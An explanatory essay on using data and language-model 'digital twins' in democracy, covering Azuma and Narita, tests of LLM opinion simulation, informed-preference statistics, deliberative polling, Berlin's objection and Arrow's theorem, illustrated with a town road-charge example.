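The comparison with vectors adds little. If each resident's desire is an arrow, the sum of the arrows points the same way as their average, so Azuma's general will is an average of private wants, with all the difficulties of the averages discussed earlier. Roth and Schäfer also question Azuma's use of Rousseau's text in *Rousseau meets Azuma*, a review written as an imaginary conversation between Rousseau and Azuma. They argue that "communication" in Rousseau's French meant a tie between people, so the passage is a warning about lobbying and factions. This supports Waldron's reading of the same chapter.

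According to Roth and Schäfer, Azuma first planned a democracy that would run entirely on such a database, but changed his mind while writing the book in monthly instalments. In the final version, the database makes up for the limited reach of deliberation, and deliberation stops the database from dominating. His prototype is Niconico, a Japanese video site where viewers' comments run across the picture. Politicians would debate with a similar stream of reactions in view and would have to take the mood into account.

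He put the point more plainly in a 2013 lecture, recorded in the notes *The World and Japan 100 years from now*, where he compares the general will to a budget. A government may be unable to carry out a good policy because it lacks money or because people's feelings are against it. On this view, a wave of angry posts about an £8 charge would mean that the council cannot impose £8 for now. The posts would not count as a vote for free entry, and the council would still have to debate what to do. Someone would also have to decide how much anger rules a policy out, and that decision could matter more than the debate.

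Teraoka argues for the scheme mainly because it includes people who take no interest in politics. Deliberation leaves them out, and their lack of interest may itself result from how society works. Including them is an advantage over the council's survey. But Roth and Schäfer point out that a database of online activity excludes people who are rarely online, and they doubt that anyone has the right to treat a chat between friends as a political statement without asking the friends.

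The most damaging objection is that it is unclear what the records mean. Searches and clicks show impulses as well as considered wishes. A resident who is late for work and searches for the nearest parking space leaves a record of wanting to drive, while her settled view that the centre has too many cars may leave no record. The records can also fail to show whether someone supports or opposes something. Public Seminar's *otaku philosophy* (2015) gives the example of Google's page ranking, which counts links to a page without judging them, so critics who link to a hateful page to attack it may help it rise. A count of posts about the road charge would have the same problem unless another model sorted support from opposition, and the people who built that model would then be deciding what the public's unconscious contains.

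### Narita's democracy without elections

The economist Yusuke Narita would give such data far more power. He sets out his proposal in *Democracy in the 22nd Century* (Narita, 2022), whose last chapter includes a section called "Toward Democracy without Elections". *成田悠輔 著『22世紀の民主主義』* (Sugitani [杉谷], 2023), a review in Japanese, describes two steps. Algorithms first analyse data on people's everyday behaviour to learn which issues matter to them and which results they prefer. They then use evidence about the effects of policies to choose the ones that deliver those results. Nobody needs to deliberate, and an election is at most one source of data among many. Narita predicts in the book's subtitle that politicians will become cats, because a mascot could do their job once they had nothing left to decide.

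Azuma and Narita would collect the same kind of data. Azuma's council would consult the data and then argue about the charge, whereas Narita's algorithm would use the data to set it.

Narita had presented the case against existing democracies a year earlier in *The Future of Democracy*. It reports work with Ayumi Sudo, a student at Yale, which found that democracies had grown more slowly than autocracies since 2001, especially where politics was attentive to public opinion, and had more COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020. This comparison is weak evidence that democracy was the cause. Poor countries can grow quickly by catching up with rich ones, and Narita describes the fast-growing autocracies as poor.

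If governments fail because they follow public opinion too closely, as Narita argues, measuring it constantly could make matters worse. Narita can reply that behaviour reveals what people want more reliably than the opinions they express on social media, which he blames for much of democracy's trouble. But some of the clicks and posts in the new data would also come from social media.

Sugitani doubts that speed is an advantage. A system that showed the public's wishes in real time might show that they change from day to day, which could leave a government unable to decide anything. Azuma himself raised this worry in a 2019 discussion that Sugitani quotes. An election every few years ignores most short-lived swings of mood, and whether that is good depends on whether the mood is justified.

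Sugitani's other main objection is to Narita's idea of value judgements based on evidence. The example is Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Whether to amend it depends on how people see the international situation, how they understand the last war, and what sort of country they want Japan to be. Evidence can inform the first judgement, but it cannot settle the other two. An algorithm could still count preferences, but polls often show the two sides close to even, so the constitution could change each time a crisis abroad shifted opinion.

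### How researchers built digital twins in Brazil

A prediction is a model's estimate of how a person would answer, based on data about that person and others. It misses whatever those data leave out, and checking it requires the person's real answer.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested this approach with the volunteers from Brazil's 2022 election. A website showed each volunteer two proposals at a time and asked which one they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Lula and his right-wing opponent, Jair Bolsonaro. One choice was between clean energy and subsidised pharmacies. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices, about 33 each. These choices show which proposal a person prefers, but not whether she would support both or neither.

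The researchers randomly split the volunteers in half. For each choice made by a volunteer in the first half, they wrote a short text that gave the volunteer's characteristics, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, followed by the two proposals and the one the volunteer chose. They wrote every text twice, with the proposals in opposite orders, because language models tend to favour an option for its position. They then fine-tuned several models, training them further on these texts and adjusting a small part of each one. They gave the models descriptions of the volunteers in the second half and compared the predicted choices with the real ones.

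The four models in the 2024 version correctly predicted between 69% and 77% of individuals' choices, where a coin toss would get 50%. BERT, an older and smaller model, got 51%. The later version in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis fine-tuned six models and compared them with a rule that assumes volunteers always follow their party. The models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, which separated left-wing from conservative volunteers and Lula's proposals from Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the party rule gives no prediction.

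All six models were more accurate for left-wing volunteers than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for graduates than for others, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Some models also gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the order of the two proposals was swapped. Such a model would represent a resident poorly, because the vote it cast could depend on which proposal came first.

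These twins contained very little information about the people they represented. Two volunteers with the same recorded characteristics would get the same prediction, so the method was closer to Simulmatics's 480 voter types than to a model of an individual citizen.

The researchers gave each proposal a *win rate*, the number of times volunteers chose it divided by the number of times it appeared in a pair. They checked how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 volunteers. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the full group's win rates that the sample's win rates account for. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, gave an R² of roughly 30%. When a model trained on that sample predicted the choices of a fifth of the remaining volunteers, R² rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

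The small number of choices helps explain the large gain at 5%. Thirteen people make about 425 choices, so each proposal appears only about 13 times and its win rate depends heavily on chance. With so little data, almost any sensible extra information would help. In the 2024 version, predictions improved the results only when the sample was below 30% to 40% of the group. These percentages do not carry over directly to a town, because the group was so small. The council's 2,000 respondents are only 5% of the town's adults, but they would provide far more data on three charges than 13 volunteers did on 67 proposals.

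R² also has a weakness as a test, because it can be high when the predictions rank the proposals correctly but exaggerate or understate the gaps between them. Such predictions are good enough for deciding which proposals to discuss first, but not for announcing that 55% of residents support a charge.

Gudiño-Rosero got a larger improvement when the model saw some of a volunteer's own choices and predicted the rest. For the town, this suggests that predicting what the 2,000 respondents think of a new £5 charge would be more promising than predicting any views of the other 38,000. The Brazilian experiment shows what was possible in 2024 with models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2, that are now several generations old.

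### Tests on newer models

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a much larger test that Pew ran that year. Researchers built a twin for each of several thousand people who had answered surveys between January and April. Each twin began with a profile that included income, county, religious attendance and past votes, along with 71 more items from a survey of political attitudes the year before. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, wrote notes on each profile. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the new survey one question at a time, and was shown its previous answers so that they would stay consistent.

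Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins' results differed from the real surveys' results by an average of 12 percentage points. The errors varied by group.

| Group | Average error across three surveys (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
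| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| No education beyond high school | 13.6 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 13.1 |
| Aged 65 and over | 12.8 |

Estimates for small groups are noisier, which may explain part of the difference for Black and Asian adults, but it cannot explain the result for Republicans, who make up a large part of the sample. The pattern by politics and education matches the one in Brazil, although the models and method differed. An average error of 12 points is several times the 2.2-point margin of error for a good random sample of 2,000, so a council that replaced such a sample with twins like these would probably get a less accurate overall figure.

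Predictions also depend on the choice of model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 6,700 profiles. Their average errors were similar, at 13.3 and 11.4 points, but they were accurate on almost entirely different questions. In the real survey, 69% of adults were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, while Claude predicted 70% and GPT predicted 100%. A town that switched models could therefore get different results even if its residents' views had not changed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better, but a council would need to run a real survey to find out.

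### Lost variety and new issues

Many of the twins' errors came from making groups look more uniform than they are, and others came from missing recent changes in opinion. The table shows some of the widest gaps in Pew's results.

| Opinion or expectation | Real respondents | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 42% | 97% |
| Democrats who think fortunes over $1 billion are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
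| Adults who think China gains more from trade with the United States | 42% | 98% |
| Republicans who accept face coverings for immigration officers at work | 67% | 35% |
| Republicans who approve of US strikes on Iran | 67% | 93% |

The first row looks like a stereotype, and the second turns an opinion that many Democrats hold into one that nearly all of them hold. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the real respondents.

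Trying to predict each person correctly loses some of the variety in people's views. Imagine 1,000 residents who look identical in the town's data, of whom 600 support the charge and 400 oppose it. The best guess for each resident is support. A model that always guesses support predicts 60% of individuals correctly, but its total shows unanimous support. If the model instead assigns support to a random 60% of residents, it gets the total right but predicts only 52% of individuals correctly on average, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A designer who wants twins to vote on behalf of particular people and also wants an accurate total therefore has to trade some accuracy on one for accuracy on the other, unless better data can distinguish supporters from opponents.

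Conventional statistical models also have this problem. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models kept about 84% of the real variance, a measure of how spread out answers are, while a conventional model trained on the same population kept 72%. The conventional model was 6 percentage points more accurate at predicting individual answers. Simulated respondents did far worse in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), keeping only about 24% of the variance across 27 survey questions. These experiments used such different surveys and methods that a town could not assume these figures would apply to it.

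*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulated publics were more polarised than real ones and less varied within each party. Adding random noise to the answers did not fix this, but giving each simulated person a stable leaning of their own helped. The method reproduces the spread of opinion in a group but does not match particular people, and the paper warns against using a simulated public in place of a survey.

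If the council only wants a total, it may not need twins. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly how opinion divides within a group was generally more accurate than simulating the group's members one by one. This method makes the opposite mistake about political groups, understating how much their members agree. The council would also have no basis for claiming that each resident has a representative, which is much of the appeal of augmented democracy.

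The twins also made errors on new issues and when opinions changed. Pew Research Center found that real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' figure was 46% both times, close to the real figure from early 2025. Most of the error came from Republicans, whose approval had fallen. The twins also understated public acceptance of masked immigration officers and overstated support for the war with Iran. Yet their average error on more than 120 questions that Pew had asked in earlier years was 12 points, the same as for the surveys as a whole.

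Training a model on local answers may not solve this problem. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested models with and without fine-tuning on questions for a 2026 survey, using respondents' answers from 2025, and specified its main tests in advance. For most questions, the simulated answers were distributed clearly differently from the real ones, and fine-tuning did not change this. The simulated rankings were still informative, so a council might use simulation to decide which versions of the charge to put to residents, provided that it then asks them.

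The same experiment found that the simulation overstated how much residents know. On one item, the untrained model predicted that 4% of people would know nothing about the subject, but the real figure was 56%. Pew found a similar gap on a question about data centres, where 26% of adults and 3% of twins answered "nothing at all". Twins like these would supply well-informed opinions on questions, mostly minor ones, about which many residents have no opinion.

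### Predicting support from interviews

Richer data about each person may make their twin more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that twins built from interviews predicted people's answers to a general social survey 83% as accurately as people repeated their own answers, compared with 74% for twins that had only demographic data. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the 83% to 86%. But *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) cites another experiment in which twins with full personal profiles were no more accurate than those with demographics alone. The council would therefore have to test whether extra questions improved the twins enough to be worth residents' time.

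*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applied the interview method to new policies. An AI interviewer spoke with 90 Americans about their lives and two issues: the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. A user of Agora writes a policy on one of these issues. GPT-4.1 then reads each transcript and predicts that person's support for the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The screen shows a figure for each person, arranged from opponents to supporters. The user can click on a figure to hear about a minute of that person's recorded interview, then change the policy and see how predicted support changes.

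Ravi and colleagues tried the system, a teaching tool, with 44 students. Those who could explore the interviews reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted totals, and the policies they wrote acknowledged more points of view. This is modest evidence about teaching, since the group was small and most of the measures were self-reported.

The study provides limited evidence on whether the predictions are right. The researchers compared them with votes the interviewees had cast before their interviews, on a $30 federal minimum wage and on preference for domestic applicants. The predictions were 82% accurate, but the interviewer had asked about both issues, so the transcripts often contained the answer. The figure also depends on how one-sided the votes were. If 80% of interviewees had opposed the $30 wage, a model that always predicted opposition would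 have been right 80% of the time on that question.

A council would want the system to predict how support changes when someone adds an exemption or lowers a figure, but Ravi and colleagues did not test those predictions against real answers. The students also had a reason to exploit any errors in the model's predictions, because those whose policies won the most predicted support received a $50 bonus. The researchers could find out how often such errors inflated a policy's predicted support by asking the 90 interviewees to vote on the winning policies.

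## Estimating what citizens would want if they were informed

Even a perfect prediction of residents' answers would reproduce their mistakes. A resident's view of the road charge depends on what she values and what she believes the charge will do, and only the beliefs can be factually wrong. Suppose a woman drives into the centre twice a week, so a £3 charge would cost her £6. Faster buses would be worth £20 a week to her because her children use them, but she thinks the charge has only a 20% chance of speeding them up. The charge is therefore worth 0.2 × £20 − £6 = −£2 a week to her, and she opposes it. If the true chance is 70%, the charge is worth £8 a week to her, and she would support it if she knew. Her neighbour drives in just as often but values faster buses at only £5 a week. Even at 70%, the charge is worth −£2.50 a week to him, so learning the true chance would not change his opposition.

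A council that follows the woman's stated view gives her a result she would reject if she knew the facts. This is the argument for correcting her view. The council could avoid some of these mistakes by asking people about outcomes instead of policies. Otherwise, it has to estimate what they would say if their beliefs were accurate.

### Predicting support at full knowledge

Political scientists developed a statistical method for estimating this in the 1990s. Some of their colleagues had argued that ignorance does little harm, because voters use shortcuts such as endorsements, or because individual errors cancel out in a large electorate. *Uninformed votes* (Bartels 1996) tested these claims by comparing Americans' votes for president with estimates of how they would have voted if "fully informed". *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) made the same comparison for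 policy opinions, using national surveys from 1988 and 1992.

Althaus's version needs three things from each person: an opinion on the policy, personal details such as income and occupation, and a score on a short test of political knowledge. A simplified version of the model, with one personal trait, is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *K* + *c* × *X* + *d* × *K* × *X*.

Here *p* is the probability that the person supports the policy, *K* is the knowledge score, from 0 to 1, and *X* is the trait, for example 1 for people who drive to work and 0 for everyone else. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit the survey. The last term, the interaction, allows knowledge to affect drivers and non-drivers differently. The researcher then sets everyone's *K* to 1, keeps each person's *X* the same, recalculates each person's *p* and averages the results.

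Bartels studied six presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992, and in *How smart is the American voter?* puts actual votes about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Voters' lack of information had a much smaller effect on the totals. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reports that sitting presidents or their parties did almost 5 percentage points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better, but that the same candidate would have won every time. In a 2003 book, Althaus found that full information moved individuals' views on policy by an average of 12.8 points but the public's overall view by only 6.5, because some of the individual changes cancelled out.

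Suppose 1,000 of the town's residents answer a survey about the £3 charge. Of the 600 who are poorly informed, 30% support it, and of the 400 who are well informed, 60% do. Actual support is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42%. If the 600 would support the charge at the same rate as the 400 once they knew as much, informed support is 60%, which is a majority.

### When knowledge stands in for something else

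The same figures could arise if knowledge had no effect on anyone's opinion. Suppose that 70% of well-off residents and 20% of poorer residents support the charge, whatever they know, and that well-off residents are more likely to be informed.

| | Well-off residents | Poorer residents | Support for the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 320 | 80 | 60% |
| Poorly informed | 120 | 480 | 30% |
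| All | 440 | 560 | 42% |

Informing everyone would leave support at 42%. The simple correction still gives 60%, because it treats poorer residents' objections to paying as if they were mistakes about the scheme.

A model that includes income avoids this error by comparing informed and uninformed people with similar incomes. It can't make the same kind of comparison for something the survey didn't measure. If the table's two columns showed people who like busy town centres and people who don't, and nobody had asked about that, the model's estimate would again be 60%.

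Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare this method to judging statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, by the health of those who take them. People on statins may have more heart disease than others, because doctors prescribe the drugs to those already at risk. Likewise, among people of the same age, income and education, something must explain why some know a lot about politics. They may be more ambitious, or enjoy collecting facts that confirm their prejudices, and these traits can affect their opinions directly. Ingham and Wiens conclude that the method works only if the survey records every such trait, which they think unlikely.

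Ahlstrom-Vij's example shows how much the choice of traits to hold constant matters. It uses a 2017 survey that asked 2,194 people in Britain how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, along with six knowledge questions. Correcting for knowledge raised support for Remain from 49.4% to 54.5%. Leaving party loyalty and union membership out of the traits held constant raised the corrected figure to 55.7%, while adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes lowered it to 51.9%. The estimated effect of information ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points.

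Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave out authoritarian attitudes, because knowledge may influence how people express them, and suggests averaging several reasonable models where people disagree. All three models moved the result in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. But averaging would not remove an error that all the models share, such as leaving out the same trait. The lowest estimate is also close to an even split. The main model used the 1,467 people with complete answers, and even a simple percentage from a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

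The test is another weak point, because its questions are typically about who holds an office or which party controls a legislature. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who know such things usually know a lot more about politics. That is plausible for a national election, but a resident could name the whole cabinet and still be wrong about where the road-charge money goes. The council would do better to test knowledge of the charge itself.

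### Informing people and asking them again

To account for the missing traits, the council could run an experiment in which it gives a randomly chosen half of its 2,000 respondents an accurate account of the charge, then asks all of them the same question. Both halves would have about the same mix of incomes and outlooks, so if support differed by more than about 4.4 percentage points, the account would be the likely cause.

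Deliberative polling combines information with discussion. Organisers poll a random sample of the public, bring the participants together to learn about and discuss the issues, and then poll them again confidentially. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

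Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, with briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked. They met in moderated groups of about 13, and each group agreed on questions for panels of experts. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend, as did a comparison group of 844 voters who stayed at home.

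The parties began far apart on 26 proposals, with at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Stanford News (2021) reports that they moved closer together on 22 of these, significantly on 19, while the comparison group changed little. This is good evidence that the event changed people's minds, but it does not show that their new views were better informed in every case. People can also move towards each other out of politeness, though confidential questionnaires reduce that risk.

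Fishkin and colleagues brought people together partly because earlier deliberative polls had found little or no change among participants who received only information. This is awkward for the statistical method, because if facts alone change few minds, much of the difference between informed and uninformed people probably comes from something else. Althaus replies, and Ahlstrom-Vij agrees, that being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire, so people may leave a deliberative poll without them. But on that view, the corrected figure describes people who have acquired new habits of thought, and may have come to want different things in the process, rather than the town's residents with only their mistakes removed.

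It is unclear how long deliberative polls change people's views. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found differences in how participants intended to vote about a year later, but PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, says that people ultimately returned to their old views. If residents supported the charge on Sunday evening and opposed it again by the following autumn, the council would have to decide which view was the informed one. The residents might have forgotten the arguments, or noticed something the briefing left out.

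AI could make these events cheaper. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited nearly 600 Americans for a deliberative poll that used an AI-assisted moderator and covered 76 political reforms. But cheaper events would still change only the minds of those who attend. If 200 residents came to support the charge after a weekend's discussion, the views of the other 39,800 adults would stay the same. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll gives a hypothetical will, not the public's actual one.

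### Counting informed preferences as votes

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives better-informed citizens more political power. In one version, which Brennan (2016) calls a "simulated oracle", all citizens state which candidates and policies they support, take a test of basic political knowledge and give their demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what a public with the same demographics would support if it were better informed, and the government acts on the result. *In defense of epistocracy* (2022) calls this idea enlightened preference voting.

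Brennan argues that this avoids a standard objection to epistocracy. Extra votes for people who pass a test would favour older, richer and whiter citizens, who tend to score higher. The oracle instead counts each group in proportion to its share of the population. He also suggests that voters could choose the test, since they may be able to say what a good voter should know even if they couldn't pass it.

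In Marginal Revolution's *For Epistocracy* (2018), Brennan says that everyone could vote, including children. But in the road-charge example, the corrected figure is 60% whatever the 600 poorly informed residents said, because the method replaces their answers with those of the other 400. If the model includes income, it replaces poorly informed residents' answers with those of informed residents who have similar incomes, but the poorly informed still affect the result only through the size of their income group.

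With a range of test scores, an ignorant resident's support for a policy can even lower the estimate of informed support. Suppose equal numbers of residents get none, half or all of the questions right, and a statistician fits a straight line through the three groups' levels of support to estimate support at full marks. The estimate equals 5/6 of the support among the top scorers, plus 1/3 of the support among the middle group, minus 1/6 of the support among those who scored zero. If more of the zero scorers came to support the charge, the line would rise less steeply and the estimate of "enlightened" support would fall. More flexible models can reduce this effect, but it is hard to say that people have a vote when their support may count against the policy they favour.

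This is also a problem for Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposes much the same system, called "modelled democracy", as a way to deal with public ignorance without restricting the right to vote. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* suggests a use of models that avoids the problem. A voter could use a model to see how she would probably vote if she were informed, and take that into account before casting an ordinary ballot.

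### From better facts to better judgement

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people not only knew more but also thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these imagined wishes agree, which is what "coherent" refers to.

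Althaus can compare uninformed people with real informed ones, but nobody has yet become the person Yudkowsky describes, so there is no one to compare the machine's answer with. The changes may also interact. If a resident would weigh other people's time differently after thinking for longer, the result depends on how her values develop, and perhaps on the order in which she meets the arguments. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. If the distance were great enough, she could not tell a correct answer from an error.

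*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) tests a much more modest form of this with language models. A delegate votes as constituents would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to his electors in Bristol in 1774. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, and four models then voted on their behalf in both roles.

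As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare after a yes and after a no, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores, using a discount factor to give later periods less weight, and recorded whichever vote had the higher total. With a factor close to 1, later periods count almost as much as earlier ones. A second version weighed one short-term score against one long-term score. The table shows support for some of the proposals when the trustees gave most weight to the long term.

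| Proposal | Claude Sonnet as delegate | Claude Sonnet as trustee | GPT-4o as delegate | GPT-4o as trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict carbon emissions | 68% | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| Raise tariffs on most imports | 63% | 99% | 60% | 56% |
| Provide universal healthcare | 63% | 96% | 65% | 100% |
| Increase immigration | 59% | 77% | 66% | 98% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 36% | 28% | 65% | 95% |

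Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees come closer to expert opinion where experts agree, as on carbon emissions. Where experts disagree, trustees move towards the vote the model gives without a biography. Tariffs are an exception to the first finding, because Claude Sonnet as trustee moved further from economists' support for free trade. On the minimum wage, the two trustees moved in opposite directions, so the estimate of a citizen's long-term interest depended on which company's model made it.

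The biggest changes came in votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes. The experiment does not show that the trustees served anyone's interests, since the voters were fictional and could not be asked. It also used models several generations old, and newer ones might disagree less. But near-unanimous support for universal healthcare among 100 voters with different incomes, faiths and politics suggests that the trustees were doing more than correcting factual mistakes. Some people oppose public healthcare because they want a smaller state, and better information about hospitals would not necessarily change that preference.

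### Berlin's objection

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned that such corrections can be used to justify coercion. People begin by thinking of freedom as self-mastery, and so divide a person into a rational "real" self and an everyday self with passing desires. Someone then claims to know what the real self wants. This lets a ruler force people to act on it while denying that he is using force, on the grounds that their real selves have chosen the same thing. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified. He objected to treating what a man would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses, which he called a "monstrous impersonation".

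In Rousseau's theory, a citizen who is outvoted learns that he was mistaken about the general will. In Marx's, "false consciousness" hides workers' own interests from them. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus, 2010) traces the modern attempt to tell when opinions and interests conflict to Marx's idea. Both theories let someone else claim to know people's real will or interests better than they do. A council would be doing something similar with a regression if it announced 60% support for the charge when 42% of residents had said they supported it.

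Ahlstrom-Vij holds that people's informed preferences are their real ones, and uses regret to argue for this. Someone might vote to cut immigration only because he thinks it will help the economy, and later learn that it hurts the economy. He will regret his own vote more than a stranger's identical vote, and Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the best explanation is that the voter acted against what he had really preferred all along. Correcting votes is not paternalistic in the way that forcing someone to wear a seat belt is, because votes affect other people.

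The regret argument is persuasive about that voter, who learned the facts and disowned the vote himself, but it doesn't show that anyone else could have disowned it for him beforehand. The point about paternalism doesn't answer Berlin either. He objected to a false statement about who had made the choice, and that objection applies whether or not the choice affected others.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a better reply. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. The officer acts on a belief about what the man would want if informed, and nobody would call that impersonation. But the officer corrects him on a single fact and leaves his aims alone, and the man can confirm the fact himself a moment later. Correcting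 a resident's belief about where the road-charge money goes could meet these conditions, but deciding how much she ought to care about the next thirty years could not.

Mill's officer also acts only because there is no time for a warning, whereas a town considering a road charge has plenty of time. The council can send the 600 poorly informed residents the facts and ask them again, or ask only a random sample of them if the question is minor. If their support rises to 60%, they have changed their own minds and the council no longer needs the estimate. If it stays at 30% and the council kept the estimate anyway, on the grounds that these residents still didn't understand, it would be acting as Berlin feared.

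## Combining individual preferences into one choice

The council needs an aggregation rule to turn its residents' rankings into one choice, whether it got those rankings by asking, predicting or correcting. In the earlier example, four of the seven residents ranked "no charge" first, two ranked £3 first and one ranked £8 first. "No charge" therefore wins if the council counts first choices, but £3 wins if it counts Borda points.

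Condorcet proposed another test in 1785. The winner should be the option that beats each of the others in a one-to-one vote. This option is now called the *Condorcet winner*. The table shows how many of the seven residents prefer the option in each row to the option in each column.

| | Over no charge | Over £3 | Over £8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | – | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| £3 | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |
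| £8 | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |

No charge beats both of the others by four to three, so it is the Condorcet winner. The totals in the last column add up the votes each option wins across all the comparisons, and they equal its Borda points. Mackie uses this connection in *Democracy Defended* (2003) to explain the old dispute between the two methods. Condorcet's supporters say that a majority prefers no charge to £3 and that nothing else should matter. Borda's supporters say that £3 wins more votes in total. Nobody ranks £3 last, while three of the seven rank no charge last.

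A drawback of Borda's method is that an option hardly anyone wants can change which of the others wins. Here, £3 wins when £8 is on the survey, but if the council drops £8, the no-charge option beats £3 by four to three.

Counting only first choices has a worse defect, because it can select the option that most voters rank last. In an example of Mackie's, 40 of 100 voters rank A first and the other 60 rank it last, but A wins because those 60 split their first choices between B (25) and C (35). B beats both rivals in head-to-head votes, which is Condorcet's test, and also wins on Borda points. Mackie thinks the two methods agree like this in most practical cases.

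### When majorities go round in a circle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose only three residents vote:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No charge | £3 | £8 |
| Ben | £3 | £8 | No charge |
| Cath | £8 | No charge | £3 |

Cath thinks that £3 would annoy drivers without keeping any of them at home, so she wants a high charge or none. Ann and Cath prefer no charge to £3, Ann and Ben prefer £3 to £8, and Ben and Cath prefer £8 to no charge. Each resident's ranking is sensible, but the majority's preferences form a *cycle*, so two of the three residents will object to any choice the council makes.

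A system that compared two options and then compared the winner with the third would still produce a result, but it would always be the option that entered last. If it compares no charge with £3 first, no charge wins and then loses to £8. If it compares £3 with £8 first, £3 wins and then loses to no charge. The order of the comparisons would determine the result, and nobody would notice unless the system checked all three pairs.

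### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends far beyond majority voting. The now standard version of his theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it uses five conditions.

- **Any rankings allowed.** The rule gives a result whatever rankings people hold.
- **A consistent result.** If the town ranks no charge above £3, and £3 above £8, it also ranks no charge above £8.
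- **Unanimity.** If every resident prefers one option to another, so does the town.
- **Independence.** The town's ranking of two options depends only on how residents rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no resident whose preferences always become the town's, whatever everyone else wants.

No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options fails on consistency, as the example of Ann, Ben and Cath shows, and the Borda count fails on independence, as the £8 option shows.

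A simplified case shows how the proof works. Suppose there are three residents, and the rule treats all residents alike and all options alike. In the cycle above, every pair of options divides the residents two to one, and under independence the rule can use only that split to rank the pair. It must therefore treat all three pairs the same way. Following the majority each time produces the cycle, and following the minority produces the same cycle in reverse, so the rule has to call every two-to-one split a tie.

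In another case, two residents rank no charge first, then £3, then £8, and the third ranks £8 first, then no charge, then £3. The residents split two to one between no charge and £8, and also between £3 and £8, so both pairs tie. A consistent ranking must then put no charge level with £3. But all three residents prefer no charge to £3, so unanimity requires the town to rank it higher. No rule of this kind can satisfy both demands. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it does not assume equal treatment, only that no resident is a dictator.

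The theorem holds however the result is calculated, so more computing power cannot get around it. A language model that reads 40,000 rankings and returns one for the town is also an aggregation rule, so it will break one of the conditions for some set of rankings. Better data about rankings will not help, because the theorem already assumes that the rule receives every ranking in full. A computer can still search for cycles, run several rules on the same rankings and report where their results differ.

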